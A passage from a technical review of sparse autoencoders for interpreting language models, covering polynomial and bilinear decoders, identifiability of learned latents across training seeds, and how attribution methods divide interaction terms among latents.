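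The PolySAE paper also argues that the interactions capture more than co-occurrence. Across pairs of latents, PolySAE's interaction strength had a correlation of 0.06 with how often the two were active together. For the linear dictionary, the covariance of the two latents had a correlation of 0.82 with that frequency.

These correlations compare different kinds of quantity. PolySAE's interaction strength comes only from the decoder weights:

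Bᵢⱼ = λ₂‖C₂(uᵢ ∘ uⱼ)‖

where uᵢ contains latent i's weights for the 64 entries of q, and ∘ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. Covariance comes from the data. It is the average of zᵢzⱼ minus the product of the two averages. If latents could only be 0 or 1, the average of zᵢzⱼ would be exactly the fraction of tokens on which both are active, so a high correlation is almost built in. PolySAE's own latents would probably show one too.

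A fairer test would use the same quantity for both dictionaries, such as the covariance, or compare weights with weights, using the inner products of decoder directions for the linear dictionary. Another control is a PolySAE decoder with random weights. Its interaction strengths should also be nearly uncorrelated with co-occurrence, because those weights contain no information about the data. So a correlation of 0.06 rules out one explanation of the interactions, but it doesn't show that they are compositional.

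The shared projection also assigns an interaction strength to pairs of latents that are never active together. Each latent has 64 weights for q, which determine its interactions with all 16,383 others. Koromilas and colleagues are especially interested in pairs with strong interactions and low co-occurrence, which they say often correspond to meaningful compositions. Some of those strengths may be side effects of fitting the weights to other pairs.

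Latents can also interact without any product terms in the decoder. Ma, Mei and Sala (2026), in *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*, studied linear dictionaries for Gemma 3 4B, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. For each prompt, they removed the contributions of different subsets of the 16 most active latents from the activation. They measured a behaviour, such as the model's preference for the correct verb form, fitted a predictor of it on 256 subsets and tested the predictor on another 128.

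Adding up the latents' separate effects ranked the test subsets well, with an average rank correlation of 0.978. Including an effect for each pair of latents raised this to 0.996 and improved the ranking in all 18 combinations of model and behaviour. The decoder was additive, so the interactions between latents arose in the model's later layers. An interaction in the model's behaviour is therefore not evidence that the activation itself contains a product of latents.

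### Bilinear autoencoders

PolySAE multiplies latents by one another, whereas a bilinear autoencoder multiplies entries of the activation. Dooms and Gauderis (2025), in *Finding Manifolds With Bilinear Autoencoders*, introduced this design as a way to find curved features, and Dooms, Wiggins and colleagues (2026), in *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds*, developed it further. Each latent is a quadratic form, meaning a weighted sum of products of two activation entries:

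zᵢ = xᵀWᵢx

where Wᵢ is a symmetric matrix of weights.

The autoencoder doesn't reconstruct x. Its target is the product matrix X = xxᵀ, which contains the product of every pair of entries. For the activation (3, 4), the matrix has 9 and 16 on its diagonal and 12 in the other two places. The decoder reuses the encoder's matrices:

X̂ = z₁W₁ + z₂W₂ + … + zₙWₙ

The latents are quadratic in the activation, but the decoder is linear in the latents. It decomposes the product matrix into a sum in which each latent contributes a fixed pattern that a researcher can read from the weights.

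The product matrix is large. An activation with 1,024 entries gives more than a million products, which would be slow to compute and store for every token. The researchers avoid this by expanding the squared error:

‖X̂ − X‖² = zᵀKz − 2‖z‖² + ‖x‖⁴

Each entry Kᵢⱼ is the inner product of Wᵢ and Wⱼ, treated as lists of numbers. The middle term is simple because the inner product of Wᵢ with X is zᵢ. If each latent multiplies two linear readings, lᵢ·x and rᵢ·x, then Kᵢⱼ is the product of lᵢ·lⱼ and rᵢ·rⱼ. Training therefore never has to build X or X̂. The researchers call this a kernel trick, after a standard method for working with products of inputs without listing them. The computation grows with the square of the number of latents, but processing K in blocks keeps memory use close to that of an ordinary autoencoder.

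### The shapes that quadratic latents detect

Unlike a latent with a linear-threshold encoder, a quadratic latent can have a curved boundary. Dooms and colleagues compare three versions, which differ in how freely the matrix Wᵢ can combine directions:

| Version | Matrix for one latent | Where the latent is large |
|---|---|---|
| Atomic | One direction w, giving wwᵀ | Outside a slab, the region between two parallel planes |
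| Composite | A mixture of a few directions from a shared list | Outside an ellipsoid, or on one side of a hyperboloid |
| Quadratic | A mixture with no limit on the number of directions | Beyond any surface that a quadratic form can describe |

An atomic latent equals (w·x)², so it is large when the activation has a large component along w, whether positive or negative. Adding two squares, (w₁·x)² + (w₂·x)², gives an elliptical boundary. Dooms and colleagues describe this as detecting both directions together, although a large enough component along either one is enough to make the latent large. Subtracting the second square from the first gives a hyperbolic boundary, so the latent is large when the first direction is strongly present and the second is not.

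They also prove that atomic latents are far more selective than linear ones in high dimensions. For random unit-length activations with 1,024 entries, they find that (w·x)² > 0.5 is about 10⁵⁶ times less likely than w·x > 0.5. But the extra selectivity comes from a higher cut-off rather than from the squaring, since (w·x)² > 0.5 requires w·x to be above about 0.71 or below about −0.71. If the linear latent also had a cut-off of 0.71, the atomic latent would be active twice as often, because it accepts both signs.

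A composite latent can represent a whole curve where a linear dictionary would use several latents. For a circle of radius 1 in a plane, the latent can add the squares of the two coordinates. Its value is then 1 at every point on the circle and near zero for activations with no component in that plane. The latent detects the feature as a whole, which addresses the fragmentation that Bhalla and colleagues called dilution.

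But the latent's value doesn't give the position on the circle. Finding the position requires both the activation and the code, because the activation has to be projected onto the plane's two axes, which are the main eigenvectors of Wᵢ. The latent doesn't reconstruct the position either. At angle θ, the product matrix contains cos² θ, sin² θ and cos θ sin θ, but a latent that weights the two squares equally always contributes the same multiple of the identity matrix, which accounts for at most half of the product matrix's squared length. Reconstructing every point takes three latents, one more than the four-direction linear dictionary has active at once.

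### Sparse codes without exact zeros

Quadratic latents have no threshold, so they can be negative and are rarely exactly zero, which means L0 doesn't apply. The researchers instead penalise Hoyer density, which compares the sum of a latent's absolute values over a batch with the square root of the sum of their squares. It is 0 if the latent is nonzero on only one token and 1 if it is equally large on all of them. Halving all of a latent's values leaves its density unchanged, so training can't reduce the penalty by shrinking the latents.

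Dooms and Gauderis lowered the density from 0.6 to 0.2 on Qwen3-0.6B without increasing reconstruction error. Individual latents can be selective. For one that responds to possessive pronouns such as "their" and "her", 99% of 128,000 sampled values had a magnitude below 0.00002.

A strictly sparse code worked less well. When Dooms and Gauderis kept only the k largest latents, k had to exceed 500 to match the other bilinear autoencoders. Superposition may explain this, because a representation that is sparse in activation space can be much less sparse in product space. If an activation is a sum of two features, its product matrix contains the square of each and a cross term between them. A sum of 32 features gives 32 squares and 496 cross terms, or 528 parts.

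### What the reconstruction comparison measures

Dooms and colleagues trained all three versions on every second layer of Qwen3.5-0.8B, with 8,192 latents. The quadratic version had the lowest error, followed by the composite and then the atomic version. The results were similar on Gemma 3 1B and Llama 3.2 1B, although all the errors were much higher on Llama, whose activations have twice as many entries.

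Comparing errors with a linear dictionary requires a correction, because the dictionary reconstructs x while the bilinear autoencoder reconstructs the product matrix. If x and its reconstruction both have length 1, a squared error of s in x becomes 2s − s²/2 in the product matrix, so an error of 0.2 becomes 0.38. After this correction, the bilinear autoencoders had lower error than a top-k dictionary on most layers.

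This comparison still does not control for sparsity. The top-k dictionary had 32 active latents in the later paper and 50 in the earlier one, while a bilinear autoencoder can use small values of all its latents at once. The top-k dictionary was also trained to reconstruct x, not the quantity that the test measures.

An activation with 1,024 entries has 524,800 distinct pairwise products, which the bilinear autoencoder maps linearly to 8,192 latents and back. Without the density penalty and the limits on Wᵢ, the best such map would be principal component analysis of the products. Low error therefore shows that the products lie near a flat subspace with relatively few dimensions, but not that any one latent corresponds to a concept, since the same subspace has many possible sets of axes. In both papers, changing the training settings also alters the individual latents much more than the subspace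 as a whole.

The composite version gives more specific evidence of multidimensional features. Most of its latents for layer 18 concentrate in five dimensions or fewer. But this is partly a result of the sparse mixing. Only 0.1% of the mixing weights are nonzero, so an average latent combines about 16 of the 16,384 shared units. In the quadratic version, which lacks that limit, most latents spread over many dimensions. Dooms and colleagues conclude that low-dimensional structure doesn't appear unless the design imposes it.

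Plots of individual latents give examples of this structure. One latent places uses of "drug" among common addictions such as coffee, smoking and alcohol. Another separates uses of "in" by whether a time or a place follows. In the earlier study, the researchers inspected about 50 groups of latents, and roughly half showed some structure beyond a straight line. However, the plots over-represent activations far from the centre, and Dooms and Gauderis warn that leaving out weak activations can make a continuous cloud look like separate clusters.

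### What the product matrix loses

The product matrix is the same for x and −x. If the months lay on a circle centred on zero, with nothing else in the activation, January and July would be opposite each other and have identical product matrices. In a real activation, the month would appear alongside other components, and its products with those components would have opposite signs for January and July. The full matrix determines x up to an overall sign.

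An individual latent can lose more information. An atomic latent squares its reading, so it would have the same value for positive and negative sentiment if they lay at opposite ends of one direction. Ignoring the sign helps when both ends represent the same concept, because a ReLU dictionary would need two latents for it. If the ends represent different concepts, other latents have to use products with a third component to record which one is present.

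With this target, the output X̂ is a sum of matrices and generally isn't the product matrix of any activation, so there is no vector to put back into the running model. One could take the main eigenvector of X̂ and choose a sign, but this adds another approximation. Neither paper tests how the reconstruction affects the model's predictions, and both leave causal experiments on the latents to future work.

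### Claflin's integration features

In Claflin's design, the separate component for combinations of features is a neural factorisation machine, which gives each latent a learned vector vᵢ of 300 numbers. Its nonlinear part computes

½[(z₁v₁ + z₂v₂ + …)² − (z₁v₁)² − (z₂v₂)² − …]

with the squares taken entry by entry. Subtracting the separate squares leaves one product, zᵢzⱼ(vᵢ ∘ vⱼ), for each pair. Unlike in PolySAE, a latent that is active alone produces no squared term. A small network then turns the result into a contribution to the reconstruction, so the full design isn't purely polynomial. The component also has a linear part, which maps the latents directly to the reconstruction.

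Claflin trained the design on layer 16 of OpenLLaMA-3B, with 50,000 latents and 1,024 active at a time. Training the dictionary and the new component together reduced the reconstruction error from 0.275 to 0.162, which Claflin gives as a 41.3% improvement. It also reduced the excess disturbance to the model's predictions by 51.6%, measured by the KL divergence between predictions with and without the reconstruction. In linear dictionaries, this divergence tends to be several times larger than random errors of the same size would cause. Adding the component to an already trained dictionary reduced the reconstruction error by only 23%.

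Most of the gain comes from the linear part. In the joint design, the linear part alone reduced the KL measure by 50.9%, the nonlinear part alone by 8.6%, and the two together by 51.9%. Claflin points out that the nonlinear part achieves 16.5% of the total improvement with 3% of the parameters. But the two parts' gains overlap, so adding the nonlinear part to the linear one increases the reduction by only one percentage point.

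It is unclear why the linear part helps. If it receives the same sparse code as the ordinary decoder, the two matrices add up to a single matrix, so a standard linear decoder could produce exactly the same output. The improvement would then have to come from easier training or from the different latents that joint training finds. A linear dictionary trained with the same total number of parameters would help distinguish these explanations. Claflin suggests that the linear part may capture combinations that a much larger dictionary could learn.

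Claflin also looked for meaning in the interactions by training a second sparse autoencoder, with 7,500 latents, on the integration component of the version trained in two stages. On texts that varied in formality and emotion, one latent responded especially strongly to the combination of the two. Fixing it at different values changed the model's preference for groups of formal and emotional words, with an interaction between the two properties (p = 0.027). This is modest evidence, because Claflin chose the latent from among thousands for its strong response. The text that most activated the integration features was mostly words such as "that" and punctuation such as closing brackets.

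## Checking whether retraining gives the same latents

Training starts from random weights, so a second run with a different seed may produce different latents. If a researcher names a latent and the next run contains nothing like it, the name may describe that run rather than the model. A dictionary is identifiable if the data and training objective determine its latents up to harmless changes such as order and scale. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) defines this as a requirement that, with unlimited data, any two runs give nearly the same decoder directions and codes after the latents are reordered and their signs matched. This test does not require knowing the true features, and a method that fails it cannot reliably recover them.

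### Why a free decoder leaves the code open

Suppose a decoder g turns the code z into the reconstruction g(z), and let h be any invertible map. A second dictionary could use the code h(z), with a decoder that first undoes h and then applies g. Its reconstruction is

g(h⁻¹(h(z))) = g(z)

so both dictionaries have the same error on every activation, and more data cannot separate them. Lachapelle, Mahajan and colleagues (2023), in *Additive Decoders for Latent Variables Identification and Cartesian-Product Extrapolation*, use this argument to introduce the problem. The latents in h(z) may be arbitrary mixtures of those in z.

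A sparsity requirement rules out many choices of h. Suppose latents cannot be negative, each one sometimes appears alone, h and its inverse are continuous, and h never changes the number of active latents. Then h maps a code in which only latent 3 is active to a code with one active latent. That counterpart stays the same as latent 3 grows, because a continuous map cannot switch from one latent to another without passing through zero. Each latent therefore has a fixed counterpart, and by continuity, when several latents are active together, so are their counterparts.

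Two dictionaries can still give latents different values even if the same latents are active in both. The second dictionary can replace z₁ with z₁², so that 1, 2 and 3 become 1, 4 and 9, and its decoder can take the square root. Any other increasing function that keeps zero at zero also works, so the order of a latent's values is meaningful but the distances between them are not. The second dictionary can also replace (z₁, z₂) with (z₁, z₂(1 + z₁)), which keeps the same latents active but makes the value of the second depend on the first.

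These conditions rule out the tens-and-units code, but training need not respect them, because that code lowers L0.

### Independence is not enough

Independent component analysis looks for latents that are statistically independent, so that the value of one gives no information about the others. Hyvärinen and Pajunen showed in 1999 that this requirement does not determine the latents when the decoder can be any nonlinear function.

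Two independent latents with standard normal distributions illustrate the problem. Rotating each point (z₁, z₂) about the origin by an angle equal to its distance from the origin gives new latents that are also independent and standard normal, because the rotation preserves that distance and the original distribution is the same in every direction. But each new latent depends on both of the old ones, and a flexible decoder can undo the rotation. The same method works for other continuous distributions, because one can transform each latent into a normal one, rotate, and transform the results back. It does not carry over directly to latents that are often exactly zero, so sparsity provides some information that independence does not.

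Lachapelle and colleagues describe two ways to make the latents identifiable. One is to assume more about the latents, for example that they change over time in a known way or that researchers can observe interventions on them. The other is to restrict the decoder.

### Additive decoders

An additive decoder sums parts that each depend on one small block of latents, which may be a single latent. Lachapelle and colleagues prove that such a decoder can recover the true blocks up to their order and an invertible change within each block. With one latent per block, each recovered latent is an invertible function of one true latent, though the order may differ. The result allows the latents to be statistically dependent.

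The proof relies on curvature. Suppose the true decoder contains the part z₁²d, and a second dictionary mixes two latents so that z₁ = u₁ + u₂. The part becomes

(u₁² + 2u₁u₂ + u₂²)d

and an additive decoder cannot produce the product u₁u₂. If the part were z₁d instead, it would split neatly into u₁d + u₂d, and the mixture would go unnoticed. The theorem therefore fails for linear decoders, even though they are additive.

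In tests on small images of two moving balls, additive and non-additive decoders both reconstructed well. When each ball moved only vertically, the additive decoder's latents had an average rank correlation of 0.92 with the true heights, compared with 0.71 for the non-additive one.

The theorem's assumptions fit those images much better than they fit a language model:

- The data must come from an additive decoder, and the learned one must reconstruct them exactly. Real dictionaries always leave some error, and nobody knows whether language models combine all their features by addition.
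- With one latent per block, the activation needs at least twice as many dimensions as there are latents. GPT-2 Small's 768 dimensions would allow 384 latents, whereas Abraham's dictionaries for that model have up to 24,576.
- Every part must be curved enough at every point. Features that lie along straight directions do not qualify.
- The possible codes must fill out a connected region of the full latent space. Codes with only a few active latents lie on thin slices of that space.

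With 64 active latents, GPT-2 would meet the dimension requirement on any one slice, since 2 × 64 is well below 768. The theorem does not show how to join the latents from different slices.

In an ideal case, combining additivity with the earlier sparsity conditions gives a stronger result. When a latent is active alone, its contribution to the reconstruction must equal that of its counterpart in the other dictionary, which determines the nonlinear rescaling between the two. Adding these contributions gives the right reconstruction for any combination of latents. If no other code with equally few active latents gives the same reconstruction, the dictionaries can differ only in the order and nonlinear scaling of their latents. This argument allows more latents than dimensions, but it assumes exact reconstruction and latents that are sometimes active alone, and a language model's activation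 rarely contains just one feature.

### Sparse decoder structure and the linear case

*Identifiable Deep Generative Models via Sparse Decoding* (Moran, Sridhar and colleagues, 2021) restricts which latents can affect which coordinates of the data. In film ratings, for example, each film's rating may depend on only a few genres. The theorem requires every latent to have at least two anchors, which are coordinates that depend on that latent alone and in the same way. The latents must follow a joint normal distribution, and each latent's variance must exceed its covariance with any other. Anchors for the same latent then covary strongly enough to be identified, so no one has to know them in advance. The result again fixes each latent up to bending. Other coordinates may depend on products of latents, which an additive decoder does not allow.

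Moran and colleagues designed the method for tables in which each column has a consistent meaning. A neuron keeps its position from token to token, but superposition makes anchors unlikely, as illustrated by the neuron that responds to citations, HTTP requests and Korean text. Two anchors per latent also require at least twice as many coordinates as latents, the same limit that additive decoders face.

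Linear dictionaries have their own uniqueness results. Costa and Tolooshams (2026) note in *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction* that the classical ones typically assume that latents are active independently and that their directions overlap little. Features in text often occur together, which conflicts with the independence assumption.

It is also uncertain whether activations are linear in the underlying features. *Complete or Sparse* (Zhou and Klindt, 2026) studies networks that learn to classify inputs whose class probabilities are given by a linear map of the true latents, followed by a softmax. If the layer has at least as many dimensions as the rank of that map, the part of the activation that the classifier reads is linear in the latents at the best solution, and sparse dictionary learning can recover the latents under suitable conditions. If the layer is narrower,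 the best solution is generally nonlinear. In a test where the rank was 8, nonlinear encoders beat linear ones at layer widths of 2, 4 and 6, but not at 8. A language model's last layer also feeds a softmax, but the rank needed for language is unknown.

### Linear dictionaries trained from different seeds

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained pairs of top-k dictionaries that differed only in their seed. They used the Hungarian algorithm to find the best one-to-one matching between the latents in each pair, once by encoder direction and once by decoder direction. They counted a latent as shared if both matchings chose the same counterpart and both cosine similarities were at least 0.7 (an angle of at most about 45°). By this standard, two dictionaries of about 33,000 latents for Pythia-160M shared 42% of their latents,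 and two dictionaries of 131,000 latents for Llama 3 8B shared 30%.

Even with nine runs on Pythia, about 35% of a dictionary's latents appeared in no other run. Some of these latents had good explanations of what they respond to, including one for abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations. Paulo and Belrose suggest that if some features are irreducibly nonlinear, runs with different seeds may approximate them with different linear directions.

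Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 top-k dictionaries on GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents and 64 active. They looked for each latent's decoder direction in the other 95 runs, using the same cosine cut-off. On average, a latent reappeared in about 75% of those runs. About 52% of latents reappeared in at least 95% of the runs, and about 10% in at most 5%. These latents were more stable than Paulo and Belrose's, but the dictionaries were smaller and the encoder directions did not have to match.

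The unstable latents mattered less than the stable ones. They were active on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44%, and removing them changed GPT-2's predictions only slightly, even after adjusting for how rarely they were active. Longer training reduced the share of unstable latents at first, but about 8% were still unstable after 10 billion tokens.

The choice of threshold also affects stability. In a ReLU dictionary with a size penalty, only 0.3% of latents were unstable, but the dictionary explained 83% of the variance, compared with 89% for top-k. When JumpReLU and top-k both explained 90% of the variance, 4% of JumpReLU's latents were unstable, compared with 12% of top-k's, although JumpReLU used 93 active latents and top-k used 80.

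Gerasimov and colleagues argue that much of the instability comes from runs choosing different axes within the same subspace. They tested this with 100 synthetic features in 32 dimensions, with 20 of the features in a single plane. The other 80 reappeared in almost every run, but the 20 in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time, even though the runs found similar planes. A curved feature in a plane could cause the same problem. In GPT-2, however, the unstable directions have an effective rank of about 450 to 500 out of 768. Subspaces that large overlap considerably by chance, which weakens the comparison with a plane.

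Reconstruction quality is a poor guide to whether retraining gives the same latents. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) compared dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B with a reference dictionary trained on 500 million tokens. A BatchTopK dictionary trained on 50 million tokens preserved the model's predictions almost as well as the reference, but only 29% of its latents passed Paulo and Belrose's test. With 5 million tokens, 2% passed. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) therefore recommends reporting stability across seeds alongside reconstruction loss.

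### What a stronger encoder does to stability

Nelson and colleagues prove that some dictionaries allow several equally good codes, so training runs can agree on every decoder direction and still disagree on which latents are active. They measured both kinds of agreement on Pythia-160M, using dictionaries of 4,096 latents with 40 active at a time. For each activation, they divided the number of matched latents active in both runs by the number active in either.

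| Design | Reconstruction error | Similarity of directions | Overlap of active latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-k | 0.166 | 0.81 | 0.40 |
| Top-k by absolute value, so latents can be negative | 0.177 | 0.87 | 0.63 |
| The same, with a penalty on overlap between directions | 0.179 | 0.86 | 0.53 |
| The same, with a five-step nonlinear encoder | 0.148 | 0.80 | 0.38 |

An overlap of 0.40 means that roughly 23 of the 40 active latents agree. On simple synthetic data, the nonlinear encoder raised the overlap from 0.49 to nearly 1. On Pythia, it gave the lowest error but the least stable codes. Nelson and colleagues attribute this instability to optimisation, since the encoder is expressive enough to find stable codes on suitable data. All these decoders were linear, so a nonlinear encoder can reduce stability even without a nonlinear decoder.

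### Bilinear autoencoders keep the subspace

Bilinear autoencoders, whose latents are quadratic in the activation, also learn similar subspaces but different individual latents. Dooms and colleagues compared autoencoders trained with different sparsity penalties. Individual latents agreed by only 15–50% after one-to-one matching, but the subspaces they span agreed by more than 90% when the autoencoders had similar sparsity. Individual latents agreed even less between the atomic, composite and quadratic versions, though the subspaces remained similar.

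The result supports claims about the subspace more than claims about any single latent. The runs also had different settings, so the result does not show how much would change if only the seed were different.

### A procedure for comparing runs

Matching by decoder direction is impossible when latents have no fixed direction, but matching by activity works for any design.

1. Train at least five dictionaries that differ only in their seed, and the same number of linear ones with equal L0 and a similar number of weights. Public sets may not provide this. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind's interpretability team that every dictionary in its Gemma Scope collection started from the same seed.
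2. Run all of them on the same new text. A million tokens gives about 1,800 examples of a latent that is active on 0.18% of tokens.
3. For each pair of latents from two runs, divide the number of tokens on which both are active by the number on which either is. Use the Hungarian algorithm to find the best one-to-one matching, and repeat with one run's tokens shuffled to see what chance produces.
4. For each matched pair, compute the rank correlation between their values where both are active. Bending a latent's scale leaves this unchanged. Replacing z₂ with z₂(1 + z₁) would leave the overlap in step 3 perfect but usually lower the rank correlation.
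5. Compare subspaces. At each activation, increase each active latent slightly and record the direction in which the reconstruction moves. A smooth recoding that keeps the same latents active changes these directions but not the space they span, so two runs can agree on the space while their latents differ. A random subspace with r of d dimensions captures r/d of a vector's squared length on average, which gives the chance level.
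6. Report the matched share of live latents at several cut-offs, both as a plain count and weighted by how often each latent is active.

If few latents match between runs but the subspaces agree strongly, the runs seem to have learned the same structure and divided it differently. Matching small groups of latents may then work better than matching individual ones. Lachapelle and colleagues measured how well a regression tree could predict a true block of two latents from the learned block. The same test can compare groups from two runs.

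The experiments by Abraham and by Lu and colleagues described above do not include a seed comparison of this kind for sparse dictionaries with network decoders, though other published work may. The VAEase theorem does not determine what the latents mean. A useful first study would train all four combinations of encoder (standard or hidden-layer) and decoder (linear or network) from several seeds, to separate the decoder's effect on the matched share from the encoder's.

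## Attributing a reconstruction to individual latents

Attribution divides a reconstruction, or its effect on a later part of the model, among the latents that produced it. When the decoder contains interaction terms, standard attribution methods assign different values to the same latent, and some methods' values don't add up to the reconstruction.

### What the weights of a linear decoder give

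With a linear decoder, latent i contributes exactly zᵢdᵢ to the reconstruction. A language model scores each possible next token by taking the inner product of its final activation with that token's output weights, w. The latent's direct effect on the score is therefore zᵢ(w·dᵢ). If the latent's value zᵢ is 4 and w·dᵢ is 0.5, the latent adds 2 to the score. Most models first divide the activation by a measure of its size, so the calculation is exact only if that divisor stays fixed.

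The same calculation links latents at different layers. If r is a later latent's row of encoder weights, latent i directly adds zᵢ(r·dᵢ) to that latent's value before the threshold. Researchers call r·dᵢ a virtual weight and can compute it for any pair of latents without running the model.

Direct effects leave out what the intervening layers do with the change. Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, measured the full effect by removing individual latents from Gemma 2 2B's reconstructed activations, each in many contexts. Few latents changed the output scores in a consistent direction.

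### How circuit tracing uses linear decoders

Circuit tracing applies these calculations to a whole prompt. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) built attribution graphs, which show how active latents drive later latents and finally the output. They used transcoders, sparse dictionaries that predict an MLP layer's output from its input, so the latents stand in for the layer's nonlinear neurons.

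For each prompt, the method freezes the attention patterns and the normalisation divisors at their observed values, and adds an error term for whatever the transcoders miss. Only linear steps then remain between one latent's output and the next latent's threshold. The link from latent s to latent t is

(value of s) × (weight from s to t)

where the weight adds up all the linear paths from s's decoder directions to t's encoder row. Apart from constant terms, the incoming links sum exactly to t's value before its threshold.

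Later work on other kinds of model relies on the same property. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) uses it in a model that takes images as well as text as input. *DifFRACT* (2026), which traces circuits in diffusion models, decomposes each latent's value before ReLU because only that value is a sum over sources. The decomposition also works for an inactive latent, so it can show which sources kept the latent inactive. Linearity also saves computation in *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026), where one backward pass for each output score recovers the direct effects exactly.

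Virtual weights can reveal mechanisms that apply across prompts. Ameisen and colleagues found that latents for "6 + 9" and "7 + 8" feed latents that promote numbers ending in 5. But two latents that are never active together can have a large virtual weight that has no effect on the model's behaviour. The researchers call this interference, and they reduce it by scaling each virtual weight by how strongly the two latents are active together. So even with a linear decoder, finding out which virtual weights matter requires data on when latents are active together.

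### Where circuit tracing still approximates

Freezing the attention patterns hides why the model attended to a particular token. For example, when a prompt mentions "Aunt Sally" and later ends with "Aunt", Claude 3.5 Haiku continues it with "Sally". The original graph showed that information came from the earlier "Sally" but not why the model attended to that token.

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, addressed this by decomposing the attention score. Before the softmax, the score is a sum of products, each pairing a latent at the attending token with a latent at the attended token. They listed the pairs by the size of their products and did not divide each product between its two latents. In the "Sally" example, they found that the relevant attention heads attend to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in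 particular.

To credit individual attention heads, Kamath and colleagues also switched from transcoders to sparse autoencoders at every layer. The links then pass through the model's own nonlinear MLP layers. They warn that the resulting attributions may hold only close to the prompt under study.

Thresholds introduce another approximation. The derivation in *Metonymic Circuits for Abstract Concept Grounding in Vision Transformers* (2026) assumes that top-k still selects the same latents as for the original input. Li (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, tested this assumption on five public pairs of top-k dictionaries at neighbouring layers of small Pythia models. Setting one latent to zero changed the next layer's selection in 74–89% of cases. When the selection changed, the latents that entered or left the selection accounted for 73–84% of the squared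 change in the code.

On one pair, a standard graph predicted the change in the code with a median relative error of 0.739, where predicting no change would score 1. Adding the predicted changes to every latent's value before top-k and then selecting again lowered the error to 0.121. However, when Li wrote the predicted codes back into the model, the more accurate codes were worse at predicting the change in its preference between verb forms. The latents that enter or leave the selection make the decoded activation jump further than the model's own activation does.

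Ameisen and colleagues also compared the effects of perturbations in their linearised model with the effects of the same perturbations in the real one. The effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 one layer later, and the discrepancies grew over further layers.

All these approximations arise outside the decoder. A nonlinear decoder adds another at the start of every link, because dᵢ is no longer fixed. The virtual weight then changes from token to token, and the incoming links need not add up to the target latent's value.

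### One interaction, several answers

Take a decoder with two latents and one interaction term:

x̂ = z₁a + z₂b + 0.5z₁z₂c

where a, b and c are fixed vectors. If z₁ = 2 and z₂ = 3, the reconstruction is 2a + 3b + 3c, and 3c is the interaction term.

Gradient times activation multiplies each latent's value by the rate at which the reconstruction changes with it. For the first latent, that rate is a + 0.5z₂c = a + 1.5c, so the attribution is 2a + 3c. For the second, the rate is b + 0.5z₁c = b + c, so the attribution is 3b + 3c. The two attributions together contain 6c, twice the 3c in the reconstruction.

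Removing each latent in turn double counts 3c in the same way. Removing only the first latent takes away 2a + 3c, leaving 3b, and removing only the second takes away 3b + 3c.

Integrated gradients avoids this problem by averaging the gradient as the whole code grows from zero to its actual value. At a fraction t of the way, the latents are 2t and 3t, and the gradient for the first is a + 1.5tc. Its average over t from 0 to 1 is a + 0.75c, and multiplying by the latent's actual value of 2 gives an attribution of 2a + 1.5c. The same calculation gives 3b + 1.5c for the second latent.

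A latent's Shapley value, a concept from game theory, is its average contribution over every possible order of switching the latents on one at a time. If the first latent is switched on first, it adds 2a, and the second then adds 3b + 3c. In the other order, the second adds 3b, and the first then adds 2a + 3c. The averages are again 2a + 1.5c and 3b + 1.5c.

| Method | First latent | Second latent | Total |
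|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times activation | 2a + 3c | 3b + 3c | 2a + 3b + 6c |
| Removing each latent in turn | 2a + 3c | 3b + 3c | 2a + 3b + 6c |
| Integrated gradients from zero | 2a + 1.5c | 3b + 1.5c | 2a + 3b + 3c |
| Shapley value | 2a + 1.5c | 3b + 1.5c | 2a + 3b + 3c |
| Interaction reported separately | 2a | 3b | 2a + 3b + 3c, with 3c assigned to neither |

The choice of method can reverse the sign of a latent's effect. Suppose a token's output weights have an inner product of 1 with a, 1 with b and −1 with c. The reconstruction then adds 2 + 3 − 3 = 2 to the token's score. Removal and gradient times activation both give the first latent an effect of −1, while integrated gradients and the Shapley value give it +0.5.

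### The equal split is a convention

The decoder doesn't determine how to divide 3c between the two latents. The Shapley value splits it equally because its rules treat the two latents symmetrically. Dividing it in proportion to the latents' values would instead give 1.2c and 1.8c, which also add up to 3c.

The split also depends on the starting point. Zero is a natural choice for a sparse code because a latent at zero means its concept is absent. If both latents started at 1 instead, the Shapley value would give c to the first latent and 1.5c to the second, and the remaining 0.5c would already be present at the start.

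Integrated gradients and the Shapley value can also differ from each other. If the interaction term were 0.5z₁²z₂c, it would equal 6c for the same code. Integrated gradients would give 4c to the first latent and 2c to the second, because the first is squared. The Shapley value would give 3c to each. PolySAE's cubic part contains terms of this form.

An equal share also doesn't predict the effect of an edit. The first latent's share is 1.5c, but removing that latent takes away all of 3c. Reporting 2a, 3b and 3c separately gives the right prediction, because removing a latent takes away its own part and every interaction that involves it. Kamath and colleagues' lists of pairs do the same for attention scores.

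This makes the report longer. With k active latents there are k(k − 1)/2 pairs, or 2,016 when k is 64. The 128 active latents in Abraham's dictionaries would form 8,128 pairs. A cubic decoder can also combine latents in threes, and 64 latents form 41,664 triples.

A polynomial decoder's structure can shorten the list. For PolySAE's GPT-2 version, a researcher could report the decoder's 64 squares first and break only the largest into pairs.

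If each latent still needs a single number, integrated gradients from zero is easy to compute for a polynomial decoder. Gradient times activation, summed over the latents, counts the linear part once, the quadratic part twice and the cubic part three times. Dividing each part's attribution by its degree therefore gives the integrated gradients exactly. The correction matters even when only one latent is active, because gradient times activation still doubles that latent's squared term. The exact Shapley value has no such shortcut for a general decoder. With 64 active latents, it involves 2⁶⁴ subsets, so researchers would have to estimate it by sampling orderings of the latents.

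Additive decoders, such as those of Lachapelle and colleagues with one latent in each block, avoid the problem of dividing a reconstruction among latents. Gradient times activation can still be wrong when a latent's contribution is a nonlinear function of its activation.

### Network decoders made of ReLU units

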